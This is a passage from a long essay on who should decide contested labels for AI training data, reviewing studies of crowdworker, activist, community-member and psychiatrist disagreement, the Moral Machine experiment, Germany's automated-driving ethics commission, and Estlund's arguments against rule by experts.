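Better understanding may partly explain why the ratings fell, since someone who knows the dialect is less likely to mistake a greeting for an insult. But the instructions mentioned race without explaining what any expression meant, and three-quarters of the crowdworkers were White. As Sap and colleagues acknowledge, a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers. A better test would give one group a paraphrase of each unfamiliar expression and no information about the author. If their ratings fell just as far, misunderstanding would be the likely explanation. Having speakers of the dialect rate the same tweets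 would also show whether the information brings other raters closer to them.

### Activists and hate speech

People who campaign against racism and sexism probably know more than most about how both appear online. They also share political commitments, which could influence their labels independently of that knowledge. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets and compared their labels with those of crowdworkers. The activists found racism, sexism or both in about 15% of the tweets, compared with about 26% for the crowdworkers' majority vote.

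The activists applied the labels "racism" and "sexism" less often than the crowdworkers did. Knowledge could explain this if the activists were better at recognising jokes, quotations and reclaimed slurs. Shared commitments could also explain it, since the activists might have reserved the labels for attacks on groups with less power and so left out insults that the crowdworkers counted.

Waseem treated the activists as a single rater to protect their privacy, so the study has no figure for how closely they agreed. Even close agreement would not have shown whether knowledge or politics explained their labels, because people in the same movement tend to share both. A more informative study would recruit people who know as much about hate speech but reject the activists' politics, such as some free speech lawyers. If they gave the same labels as the activists, knowledge would be the better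 explanation.

Programs trained on the activists' labels also predicted those labels more accurately than programs trained on the crowdworkers' labels predicted theirs. This is weak evidence that the activists were right, because they had marked 84% of the tweets as neither racist nor sexist, and a program could score well by guessing "neither" most of the time.

On tweets where all the crowdworkers in the study agreed, their labels matched the activists' fairly well, with a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the majority label across all tweets. A developer could therefore ask activists to label only the tweets that crowdworkers disagree on, although this would miss any error that every crowdworker made.

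People may disagree about disputed posts more over values than over facts. *HateXplain* is a dataset of posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of the disagreement among the dataset's raters was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. If disagreement were spread evenly across the three pairs of labels, that share would be a third. Two raters can understand an insult in the same way and still disagree about whether it is hateful.

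### Members of the groups under attack

More recent studies recruit raters who belong to the group that a post is about. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans judged whether posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, would be toxic to the group discussed. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders reached different labels on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

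Part of the 27.5% must be due to chance, because panels of three are small. If 40% of a group's members and 40% of outsiders find a post toxic, the majority views of a panel of members and a panel of outsiders will still differ 46% of the time. But chance alone would not make outsiders consistently harsher about some groups and more lenient about others.

The researchers also came close to running the shared-facts test. They had an AI model write a comment before and after many of the posts to show both sides how the conversation might have gone. Disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups, so missing context doesn't explain most of the gap. However, the added comments didn't give outsiders the knowledge that members have, such as which remarks they hear often and what usually follows. Members could write this down for the disputed posts, and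 new outsiders could read it before rating them.

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that the labels of group members should be the gold standard. Christina Chance, who worked on that dataset, later led a study that makes this harder to accept. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to label posts containing a slur that their own community had partly reclaimed. The raters had to say whether they would want each post reported as hate speech, first assuming that its author belonged to the community and then assuming that the author did not. Whether the author belongs is often the most important factual question about a slur, and here every rater worked from the same answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was still only about 0.18 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

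Some of the remaining disagreement was about other facts, such as what a post referred to. When a post joked about women wanting a "lemonade moment", one rater took it as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. In interviews, raters also described different personal histories with the words. The study had only six to nine raters per slur, mostly from networks of AI researchers, so it can't establish what any community thinks. But the disagreement among them shows that a developer can't get a definite label just by asking one member of a community, because the answer may depend on which member it asks.

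### Whether raters use their experience

Recruiting people with relevant experience may also do little if the task gives them no reason to draw on it. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested this with 104 raters, half of whom had such experience, and 30 invented posts about immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality. All the posts sounded like ordinary opinion, but the researchers picked them because they expected people with first-hand experience to read them differently. Before rating anything, 60 of the raters talked to a chatbot about how the topic related to their own lives, then received a written summary of what they had said.

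Raters with relevant experience found the posts more relevant to their lives but did not rate them as significantly more harmful than the other raters did. The conversation had a clearer effect, raising the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings from 9.5% to 17.3%. The effect was larger among people whom the researchers had not chosen for their experience, many of whom drew on other parts of their lives.

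The conversation may have helped raters notice harm they would otherwise have overlooked. It may also have led them to infer that the researchers were looking for harm. Munir and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely because the conversation made raters disagree more, whereas a hint should have moved everyone's ratings in the same direction. This is some evidence, but people differ in how readily they respond to hints, which would also spread out the ratings. Raters could instead have a conversation of the same length about a time when someone wrongly accused them of prejudice. If their harm ratings fell, that would indicate that raters' judgments depend on which of their experiences they have just been thinking about.

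### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The Chicago experts knew things that the students didn't. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), all the raters were specialists. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences, then scored the replies using a detailed rubric with eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

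They still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Differences between the replies therefore accounted for only about 9% to 30% of the variation in scores. Anything below 0.40 is poor under a common guideline.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. Their scores for these replies were about 0.60 points from their average, followed by 0.57 for replies that risked supporting self-harm. The smallest figure was 0.46, for replies about ADHD. These differences are small, but the ordering is worrying because a developer would most want a dependable label for the replies about suicide.

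The correlations somewhat overstate the disagreement for some uses. They are lower when one psychiatrist is consistently stricter than another, even if both would rank the replies in the same order. Asking the psychiatrists for rankings, which many developers use to train chatbots, would avoid that part of the problem. The correlations also tend to be low when all the replies are of similar quality, because raters then have little real difference to detect.

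### Three clinical outlooks

In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different approach:

- Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Replies that avoided this generally did well, and A gave the highest scores on average (4.19).
- Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. B worried that someone who received a safe but cold reply might close the chat and not try again. B's average was 3.76.
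- Expert C stressed that a reply suited to one culture could be wrong for another, and that a chatbot knows very little about who is reading. C's average was 3.64.

On clarity about the chatbot's limits, for example, C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, because C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

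This disagreement would remain under the shared-facts test, at least with the facts now available. Both psychiatrists could see that a reply contained no reminder, but they disagreed about whether it needed one, and knowing more about the reply would not have settled that. But some of the disagreement may rest on a fact that nobody has yet established. A or C might change their mind if an experiment showed that reminders keep people from relying too heavily on a chatbot, or that they drive lonely people away.

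The disagreement about suicide was less clearly over values. The psychiatrists read the same messages, but they had to imagine who had written them. "I might imagine a different person than you do," B said. One might have pictured a teenager alone at night and another an adult already in treatment, and a blunt instruction to call a crisis line could suit the teenager better. The researchers could test this by adding the user's age, history and circumstances to the messages. If the scores then converged, the psychiatrists had been filling in missing facts differently. Jafari and colleagues say that better calibration could not resolve the disagreement, but their evidence supports this more for the reminders than for suicide.

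### What three raters can show

Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof, which is fair. Three qualified people disagreed despite having the same instructions and some practice, which is enough to show that expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. But three people are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists or how much a typical panel would disagree, and all three had trained in the United States.

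The study can't show that the outlooks caused the scores, either. With only one psychiatrist per outlook, we can't tell whether C's scores came from valuing cultural context or from something else about C, such as being a strict marker. The interviews came after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have found principles to fit scores they had already given. Nobody scored the same reply twice, so some scores may have been passing impressions, although that seems unlikely for C's long run of 2s. A larger study could ask thirty psychiatrists to describe their outlook before scoring, then check whether those with similar outlooks give similar scores.

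It is also unclear whether C saw the replies as unusually dangerous, as the paper concludes. The paper says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later says that higher harm scores mean more harm. C's averages on the two harm scales were above 4.7. If 5 meant the most harm, C considered almost every reply close to the worst possible, which seems unlikely for recent chatbots. If 5 was the best score, C thought the replies slightly safer than the others did, and was strict mainly about empathy and reminders.

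### Experts who agree about empathy

Specialists can agree much better on narrower questions. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and several AI models use 21 measures to rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Median agreement with the experts was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

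The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or asked about the other person's experience. They agreed less about whether a reply communicated understanding. They also noticed things that crowdworkers tended to miss. When one supporter wrote "we all wish things were different", the experts saw that this brushed the other person's feelings aside. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated those feelings.

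The results so far favour the experts, but the crowdworkers were better at judging how people seeking support said they felt. For six of the measures that asked how understood, validated or cared for the person would feel, the researchers also had that person's own answer. The crowdworkers' median agreement with those answers was 0.33. The experts' was only 0.11, although they agreed with one another about how people would feel.

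Another possible explanation, according to Kumar and colleagues, is that the people seeking support gave high ratings out of politeness. Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures, so their ratings could have matched the support seekers' without any insight. Comparing how each group ranked the replies would remove the effect of generous scoring. If the crowdworkers' rankings were still closer than the experts' to those of the support seekers, the crowdworkers were better at predicting what makes people feel understood.

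Experts' training doesn't make them an authority on how a reply made a particular person feel. They may still be right that the reply lacked a feature that usually helps. A developer who wants to record both the experts' judgment and the person's reaction needs two labels, because a reply can lack that feature and still comfort the person who receives it.

### Support that feels good and may do harm

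*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, found the opposite problem, that ordinary raters seem to miss something that may matter. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers measured how much each reply soothed the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the person's account of what happened and who was to blame.

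The friend and therapist roles both made the replies more soothing. The friend's replies also endorsed more and offered fewer new perspectives, while the therapist's did the reverse. A friend might agree with the daughter that her mother is toxic, while a therapist might say that the calls sound painful and ask what usually starts the criticism.

The researchers then showed some of the replies to 94 American adults without saying which role had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the adults rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference that could easily be chance. Two annotators with clinical training had both identified 30 instances of endorsement, but the majority of the lay raters spotted only 18 of them.

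These findings don't establish that clinicians see a danger that users miss. Agreement between the two trained annotators was only 0.40 (kappa) on endorsement, compared with 0.80 on soothing. The 30 instances were the ones they agreed on, so they were probably clearer than most. More importantly, nobody measured whether endorsement hurt anyone. Chi and colleagues say that it could plausibly make conflicts worse, but also that it can be appropriate when someone really has been treated unfairly. If the mother is as cruel as her daughter says, a reply that keeps suggesting other interpretations could do the daughter more harm than one that accepts her account.

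The shared-facts test would help here too. Researchers could point out the endorsement to lay raters, explain the possible risk, and ask again how helpful the reply was. If their ratings fell, the raters had missed something they cared about. If not, they valued having someone on their side more than the clinicians did. The test still wouldn't show how the original posters would have answered, because the lay raters were judging replies to other people's troubles.

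### When a specialist may overrule the person affected

The daughter might say that the reply encouraging the break helped her, while a therapist labels it harmful. Whether the developer should side with the therapist depends partly on what "harmful" means. If it means that the reply upset her, the therapist can only guess at what she knows directly. If it means that the reply will leave her worse off in five years, both are guessing, but the therapist may have seen how such breaks turn out.

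The therapist's experience also has gaps. Most people who are content with having cut off a parent have no reason to see a therapist about it, so therapists may meet mainly those who regret it. Someone who has cut off a parent has first-hand knowledge of only one case and may assume that other families are like theirs. A survey that followed several hundred estranged people for some years would be better evidence than either kind of experience, and a therapist who had read it would have much stronger grounds for overruling the daughter's prediction.

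Even a correct prediction of regret doesn't settle the label if the daughter would accept the risk. She might learn that many people in her position later regret the break, yet still prefer that risk to another year of phone calls. Since she would bear most of the consequences, the therapist would need a strong reason to override her view of what matters in her life. The case for overruling someone is stronger when the consequences fall on others. A young man in Chicago may insist that his hand sign was a joke, but the people it could provoke also have an interest in how it is labeled, and local experts know how those people are likely to take it.

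The case is also stronger when someone is in no state to judge. A person in a suicidal crisis may prefer a chatbot reply that agrees life is hopeless, but might be grateful a month later not to have received it. Most people would presumably want a psychiatrist's judgment to prevail in that case. But the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed unusually strongly about replies that could support suicidal thoughts. A developer who lets a specialist overrule the user would therefore often have to choose between specialists on grounds other than their shared qualification.

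## Whether the public should have the final say

A psychiatrist may judge a chatbot's reply to a suicidal person correctly and still have no right to settle the label for everyone who uses the chatbot. Patients usually agree to let a doctor treat them, but most people who use a chatbot have never heard of the people who labelled its training data, let alone agreed to follow their judgment.

### Being right and being in charge

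*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out an old argument for rule by experts: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. A similar argument would give ethicists the last word on contested ethical labels. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that only an elite knows them. The philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing the answers gives anyone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*.

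Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose one faith is true, so its believers know best what the law should be. If knowing best gave people the right to rule, these believers would have the right to rule everyone else, including people who reasonably doubt the faith. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund adds that to find out whether Catholics had a right to rule, we would only need to decide whether they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide.

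Estlund argues that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable from every *qualified* point of view. A mistaken view can be qualified, but a crazy or vicious one can't, so a racist's objection to equal rights doesn't count. Someone who believes that children owe their parents lifelong care presumably holds a qualified view, and has no obvious reason to accept that ethicists know better whether a daughter may cut off her mother. The test is hard to apply because Estlund deliberately doesn't specify exactly which views are qualified, and people also disagree about which views are reasonable.

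Estlund's objection would still apply even if a developer solved the credentials problem and found real moral experts, because reasonable people could still doubt their expertise.

Estlund is writing about states, which can jail people who disobey, whereas a company that runs a chatbot has no such power and its users can leave. Magazine editors choose advice columnists without a public vote, and few people would call that illegitimate. So a company may not need the public's permission to choose labels for its own product, provided it is honest about whose judgment the labels reflect. Estlund's argument has more force when a label applies beyond one company's product, for instance if a regulator requires every chatbot to pass a test based on it.

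### Biases that nobody can name

Estlund also questions whether an educated group would decide better. *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) examines John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely, other things being equal, but argues that it doesn't follow that the educated part would rule more wisely than the whole. His *demographic objection* is that the people who get an education may share other traits that damage their judgment more than education improves it.

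A developer could try to correct the group by choosing ethicists whose race, gender, class, religion and politics matched the population's. Estlund replies that some traits, such as hidden racism, are hard to measure, and that others may not have occurred to anyone. He imagines that educated people turn out to be more sexually frustrated and therefore rule like puritans. He doesn't claim that they are, only that the history of privileged groups makes it reasonable to suspect that some unknown trait accompanies education. A reasonable suspicion is enough to defeat a justification that all reasonable people are supposed to accept.

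An unknown trait could improve ethicists' judgment as easily as harm it, so the possibility of one gives a developer little reason to expect the ethicists' labels to be wrong. That possibility is a stronger objection to imposing the labels on people who doubt them. Testing ethicists for known biases would not answer the objection, because the tests would miss any bias that nobody has thought of.

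The objection also applies to groups other than the educated. Estlund rejects the argument that victims of injustice should have more power because they understand justice better, since the harm they suffered may also have affected their judgment. By the same reasoning, a developer could not cite superior insight to justify giving members of an insulted group the final say on hate speech. It would need another reason, such as that those members bear the consequences.

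The philosopher Jason Brennan has replied that incompetence may disqualify people from power even if expertise doesn't entitle anyone to it. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. A developer could similarly reject raters who fail a test of relevant knowledge, without calling the rest moral experts. But tests can exclude people for reasons other than ignorance. Estlund mentions the literacy tests once used in the American South, which kept poor Black citizens from voting. Checking that raters have understood that the daughter is an adult seems harmless, but requiring them to define autonomy would favour people with a particular education.

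*Authority and Expertise* reaches a conclusion like Estlund's with a different argument. In a society with many outlooks, citizens may have reason to follow different experts, so no expert has authority over all of them. One daughter might have good reason to consult her priest and another her therapist, and if the priest and therapist disagree, a single label can't match both.

### What a public vote leaves undecided

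Estlund thinks the fairness of voting is not enough to give the public the right to decide, even if experts have no such right. Tossing a coin is also fair, since everyone is equally unable to change the result, but hardly anyone would accept laws made that way. He concludes that people value democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance.

Estlund's model is a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convicted prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake. But the verdict binds him partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion help juries get things right. Estlund calls this view *epistemic proceduralism*: a decision can bind people even when it is wrong, if it came from a generally acceptable procedure that tends to be right. A poll in which people glance at the daughter's message and press a button has little of what gives a jury its authority.

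Even a careful majority can wrong a minority. Suppose a remark degrades a group that makes up 5% of the population, and only its members recognise this. A representative panel of 100 would include about five of them, so the panel would judge the remark acceptable by about 95 votes to 5. A larger panel would give the same result more reliably. Majorities can also share an error, as many did about slavery. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the jury theorem implies that adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely.

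Estlund accepts that a democratic decision can be too unjust to bind people. A developer could also set limits on what a vote can decide, for example by ruling that no vote can make it acceptable to demean someone because of their race. But someone has to write these limits before the vote, and the voters may disagree with them.

Somebody also has to choose the population, the question and the rule for combining answers. Suppose 100 people rate how harmful the reply to the daughter is, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and 55 of them give it a 2 while 45 give it a 5. If the label follows the majority, the reply is not harmful, because most people rated it below the midpoint of 3. If the label follows the average, the reply is harmful, because the average is 3.35. A developer who chooses the rule after seeing the scores is therefore choosing the label. Both rules count everyone equally,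 but the average also gives weight to how strongly people feel.

### Why crowdworkers cannot borrow the public's claim

Crowdworkers are members of the public, but nobody has appointed them to represent it. They choose to join a platform and accept a task, and the company hiring them often chooses among them, as OpenAI did when it screened raters for agreement with its own researchers. A company cannot claim that workers selected this way speak for the public, just as a court could not claim that jurors selected this way spoke for the community.

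For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) hired 93 American crowdworkers, all Facebook users, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The group was fairly evenly split between liberals, conservatives and independents, but 80% were White and 3% Black, and 56% had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers note that they were more educated than the American population. The group is too small to describe crowdworkers in general, but it shows that a politically balanced sample can still be unbalanced in other ways.

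Pan and colleagues paid workers $1.82 for a 15-minute task, to match the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. They cite an older estimate that workers on the platform earned a median of $1.77 an hour, or 44 cents for the same task. That figure may not apply to AI companies' raters today. But where pay is this low, people who can earn more elsewhere will probably stay away, and those who remain have a reason to answer quickly.

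It is less clear how much crowdworkers' moral answers differ from those of a representative sample. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked both groups whom a self-driving car should spare. In samples roughly matched to the American and British populations, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. Among crowdworkers, 92.6% wanted it to ignore gender. The crowdworkers also differed substantially from the matched samples on lawbreakers, with 53.1% preferring to save people who were obeying the law. However, the researchers had also reworded the option of equal treatment, which may entirely explain the differences. Asking both groups identical questions would show whether it does.

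The matched samples weren't perfect either. They came from Prolific, another online platform, and matched the population only roughly on age, gender and ethnicity. The American sample had 328 people in the oldest age group instead of the intended 467. The researchers then excluded 647 of 2,999 people for failing attention checks, which is a sensible way to avoid careless answers but also leaves out inattentive members of the public.

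Crowdworkers may well give the same answer as the public on many items, in which case a developer can use their answers as a cheap estimate of public opinion. But an accurate estimate doesn't carry the public's authority, just as an exit poll that predicts an election perfectly doesn't elect anyone. Even a representative sample would have that authority only if it met Coyne's condition that the developer has agreed to be bound by its answers.

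### The Moral Machine and the German ethics commission

The largest collection of lay moral judgments seems to conflict with an official rule on the same subject. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website to choose who would die when a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone. The dilemmas came in sessions of 13 and varied nine factors, including the victims' age, gender, fitness and social status, how many there were, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

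The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of saving the young was 0.49 higher than that of saving the old, so the young survived in roughly three-quarters of the choices between them.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, published 20 rules. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

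| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| People or animals | Strongly favoured people | People come first |
| More lives or fewer | Strongly favoured more | Reducing the number of injuries "may be justifiable" |
| Young or old | Strongly favoured the young | No distinction allowed |
| Women or men | Weakly favoured women | No distinction allowed |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Weakly favoured pedestrians | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved |

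The commission relied heavily on Germany's constitution. It cited a 2006 Federal Constitutional Court ruling on shooting down a hijacked plane, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others because this would treat them as mere instruments. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, one commission member responded to the Moral Machine results by saying that lawmakers would have to be guided by that ruling and that the constitution also rules out discriminatory legislation. On this view, another 40 million choices would not change the rule, because constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

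The commission was less certain about whether the number of people at risk should matter. It reasoned that programming cars to minimise casualties could be justified if doing so reduced every road user's risk equally before anyone knew who would be in an accident, and it compared this to compulsory vaccination. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on cases in which several people are already in danger, and asked for more research. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, German law now forbids ranking lives by personal characteristics but does not explicitly forbid counting them.

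Someone who wants cars to spare the young could borrow the commission's argument about risk. Everyone is young once, so a rule that favours the young gives each person more protection early in life and less later on. However, people who are already old when the cars arrive would get only the reduced protection. The argument also doesn't support the preferences about gender or status.

#### Who answered

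The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that these visitors may not match each country's population and are probably closer to internet users interested in driverless cars. The huge number of visitors does not correct for this. The number of respondents also varied widely across the 130 countries the researchers compared, from 101 to 448,125.

The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a mostly Latin American group. So the strength of the public's overall preference depends on how much weight each country gets. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences".

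#### What the question allowed

Visitors to the Moral Machine website could not say that a self-driving car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray asked some people to choose which of two groups to save and gave others the option of treating both equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Most also chose equal treatment for age and status. In a separate study, 89.9% preferred to allow a car that considered factors such as the number of lives over one that also considered personal features.

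Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the website had made people choose between Black and White victims. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but they would not have shown that people wanted racist cars. So the commission and much of the public may agree on personal features after all.

People might choose equal treatment partly because the option sounds fair and doesn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray tested this with an option that did mention killing, and most people still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status. But they were endorsing a principle, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors were looking at particular victims. Someone can want cars to ignore age and still be appalled when one kills a child instead of an 80-year-old. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash when that happens. A developer would have to decide whether to ask people for a rule or a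 verdict on each case, because the same person may give conflicting answers.

The website's scenarios also gave the car exact information about who everyone was and who would die. Real cars have to act under uncertainty, and they can brake. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best outcome.

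Some disagreement with the commission may remain even with better questions. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports experiments in which most people would sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian, in line with the commission's rule. But as the number of passengers rose, people became more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian. This disagreement is about how many people are at risk, so an option to ignore personal features would not remove it.

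#### What each side would count as correct

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a car with failed brakes should hit a 70-year-old or a 10-year-old, and it chooses the 70-year-old because the child has longer to live. If the label on that answer records which victim people choose when forced to choose, the Moral Machine results support "acceptable". If it records what the commission's rules permit, the label is "unacceptable", however many people like the answer. If it records what rule the public wants, Bigman and Gray's results also suggest "unacceptable".

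None of these labels establishes what is morally right. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow the majority but should be ready to explain why they haven't. The commission's strongest arguments are about German constitutional law, which a developer in another country could respect without being bound by it. Neither the rule nor a poll would satisfy someone who thinks a child's death is worse because the child loses more years of life.

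### Whether people accept the decision-maker

Awad and colleagues also give a practical reason to consult the public. Even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, people who disliked their answer could refuse to buy the cars. This is a reason to care about *perceived legitimacy*, which is whether people accept someone's authority. A survey can measure that, but it can't measure legitimacy itself, which is the right to decide. People may accept a ruler who has no right to rule, or reject a court that has the right to decide their case.

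Pan and colleagues measured perceived legitimacy by showing each of their 93 crowdworkers four decisions to remove or keep a Facebook post. They chose posts that people disagreed about, such as possible hate speech or misinformation. They randomly attributed each decision to paid contractors trained on the company's policy, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions, including whether the decision-maker was fair and should have the authority to decide. The combined score had a range of 20 points.

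The expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the jury and 1.8 higher than the algorithm, although the researchers had expected juries to do best because they are democratic. The panel's one-point lead over the contractors could have been due to chance. Many participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions, but one asked of the panel, "what are the experts experts in?" The question was fair, because the survey had barely described the panel.

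Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the gap between experts and juries. People may therefore say that a body has the right to decide when they mostly mean that they like its decision, even though that right is needed most when people dislike the decision.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, dealt with this by telling people to suppose that they disagreed with the decision. Their participants were 3,000 Americans in a sample matched to the national population. They rated hypothetical juries that would decide whether online content was "harmfully misleading", on a scale from 1 to 7:

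| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 3 domain experts who do not confer | 4.2 |
| 30 lay people, nationally representative, who pass a knowledge test and confer | 4.2 |
| 30 lay people, politically balanced, who pass a knowledge test and confer | 4.2 |
| 3 lay people, politically balanced, with no test or discussion | 3.6 |
| 3 lay people, nationally representative, with no test or discussion | 3.4 |
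| 3 users of the platform, with no test or discussion | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

Small, untested lay juries did worse than experts, as in the earlier study, but larger juries that passed a test and discussed the content did as well as experts. Increasing a jury from 30 people to 3,000 made no further difference. People rated a company's chief executive no higher than a coin flip, which may matter to a company that applies its own judgment.

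Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert juries, while Democrats did the reverse. But Republicans gave lay juries higher ratings when members had to pass a knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans value knowledge but distrust experts because of who the experts are. That reason for distrust is close to Estlund's demographic objection.

These results may not carry over to the daughter's question. Whether a post is misleading is partly a question of fact, and people have more reason to trust experts on questions of fact. They might therefore accept a doctor's judgment of a vaccine claim but not an ethicist's judgment of their family.

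People can also see a decision as legitimate because they were given a false description of how it was made. In Pan and colleagues' study, the researchers assigned the outcomes at random, without any expert panel or jury, and told participants so only at the end. A company could win acceptance in the same way by announcing that experts had approved its labels, but the announcement would not give it any right to decide. Estlund's test is whether people could reasonably object, not how many do. A survey can still help a developer by revealing objections that the developer then has to answer.

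### Authority from procedure

Ethics committees regularly decide contested moral questions, and people often follow their decisions. This could suggest that society already recognises moral experts. But the committees' authority may instead come from how they are set up and how they work, rather than from their members knowing more about right and wrong.

Research ethics committees fit this explanation well. A hospital or university gives its committee the job of applying laws and rules to proposed studies, much as a city employs building inspectors. Researchers have to obey the committee even if they think it has misjudged a study, although they can often appeal. The committee needs people who know the rules and the science, and an ethicist may help it reason clearly. But its authority comes from the institution, so it would keep that authority if all its philosophers resigned and the institution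 properly replaced them.

National commissions usually have less power, because they advise governments, which can ignore them. The German commission had 14 members, only one of whom was listed as a professor of ethics. Four were judges, prosecutors or law professors. The others included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the presidents of a motorists' club and an engineering academy, a consumer advocate and a Catholic bishop. This mix suggests that the commission's authority did not depend on superior moral knowledge.

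The German commission on automated driving makes more sense as a way to bring together relevant knowledge and interests. It met in full five times, divided the work among five groups and heard outside experts. It published its reasons and said where it had failed to agree, so others could challenge it. In August 2017 the government, which answers to voters, adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The rules bind carmakers only to the extent that lawmakers have put them into law, which a later parliament could change.

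Procedure doesn't remove every objection. A minister chose the members, and two of them worked for companies that the rules would affect. No member's title mentions cyclists or pedestrians, who would bear much of the risk. A different minister might have chosen a commission that allowed cars to favour children. Estlund's coin also shows that an agreed procedure isn't enough if it has no tendency to reach good answers, so the members' competence still matters. Knowing how cars brake, what the constitution says and what other people have objected to may be enough to make a committee better than chance, even if its members have no superior moral knowledge.

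An AI company that wanted this kind of authority for its label on the daughter's question could publish who sat on its committee, who chose them, what they were asked and why some disagreed. It could also let estranged parents and children challenge the result, and commit in advance to following the committee's decision. If the company keeps the right to overrule the committee whenever it dislikes the answer, the company still has the final say.

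## Ways of dividing a label between experts and the public

A company that has to label the reply encouraging the daughter to cut off her mother doesn't have to hand the whole decision to one group. The label "harmful" combines answers to several questions:

1. What has happened, and what is likely to happen next?
2. Which considerations matter?
3. How much does each of them count?
4. What label follows?

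A therapist may know most about how family estrangements turn out, and an ethicist may notice a consideration that others overlook. Neither kind of expertise shows how much the daughter's peace of mind should count against her mother's claim on her, so a developer could ask the public that question. A careful crowdworker or an AI model might then be able to work out the label from those answers.

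*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) describes what can go wrong when one rater answers everything at once. Alice, a member of the public, compares chatbot replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she knows little about medicine and prefers a reply that makes survival less likely. The developer then trains the chatbot on a preference that works against her aim.

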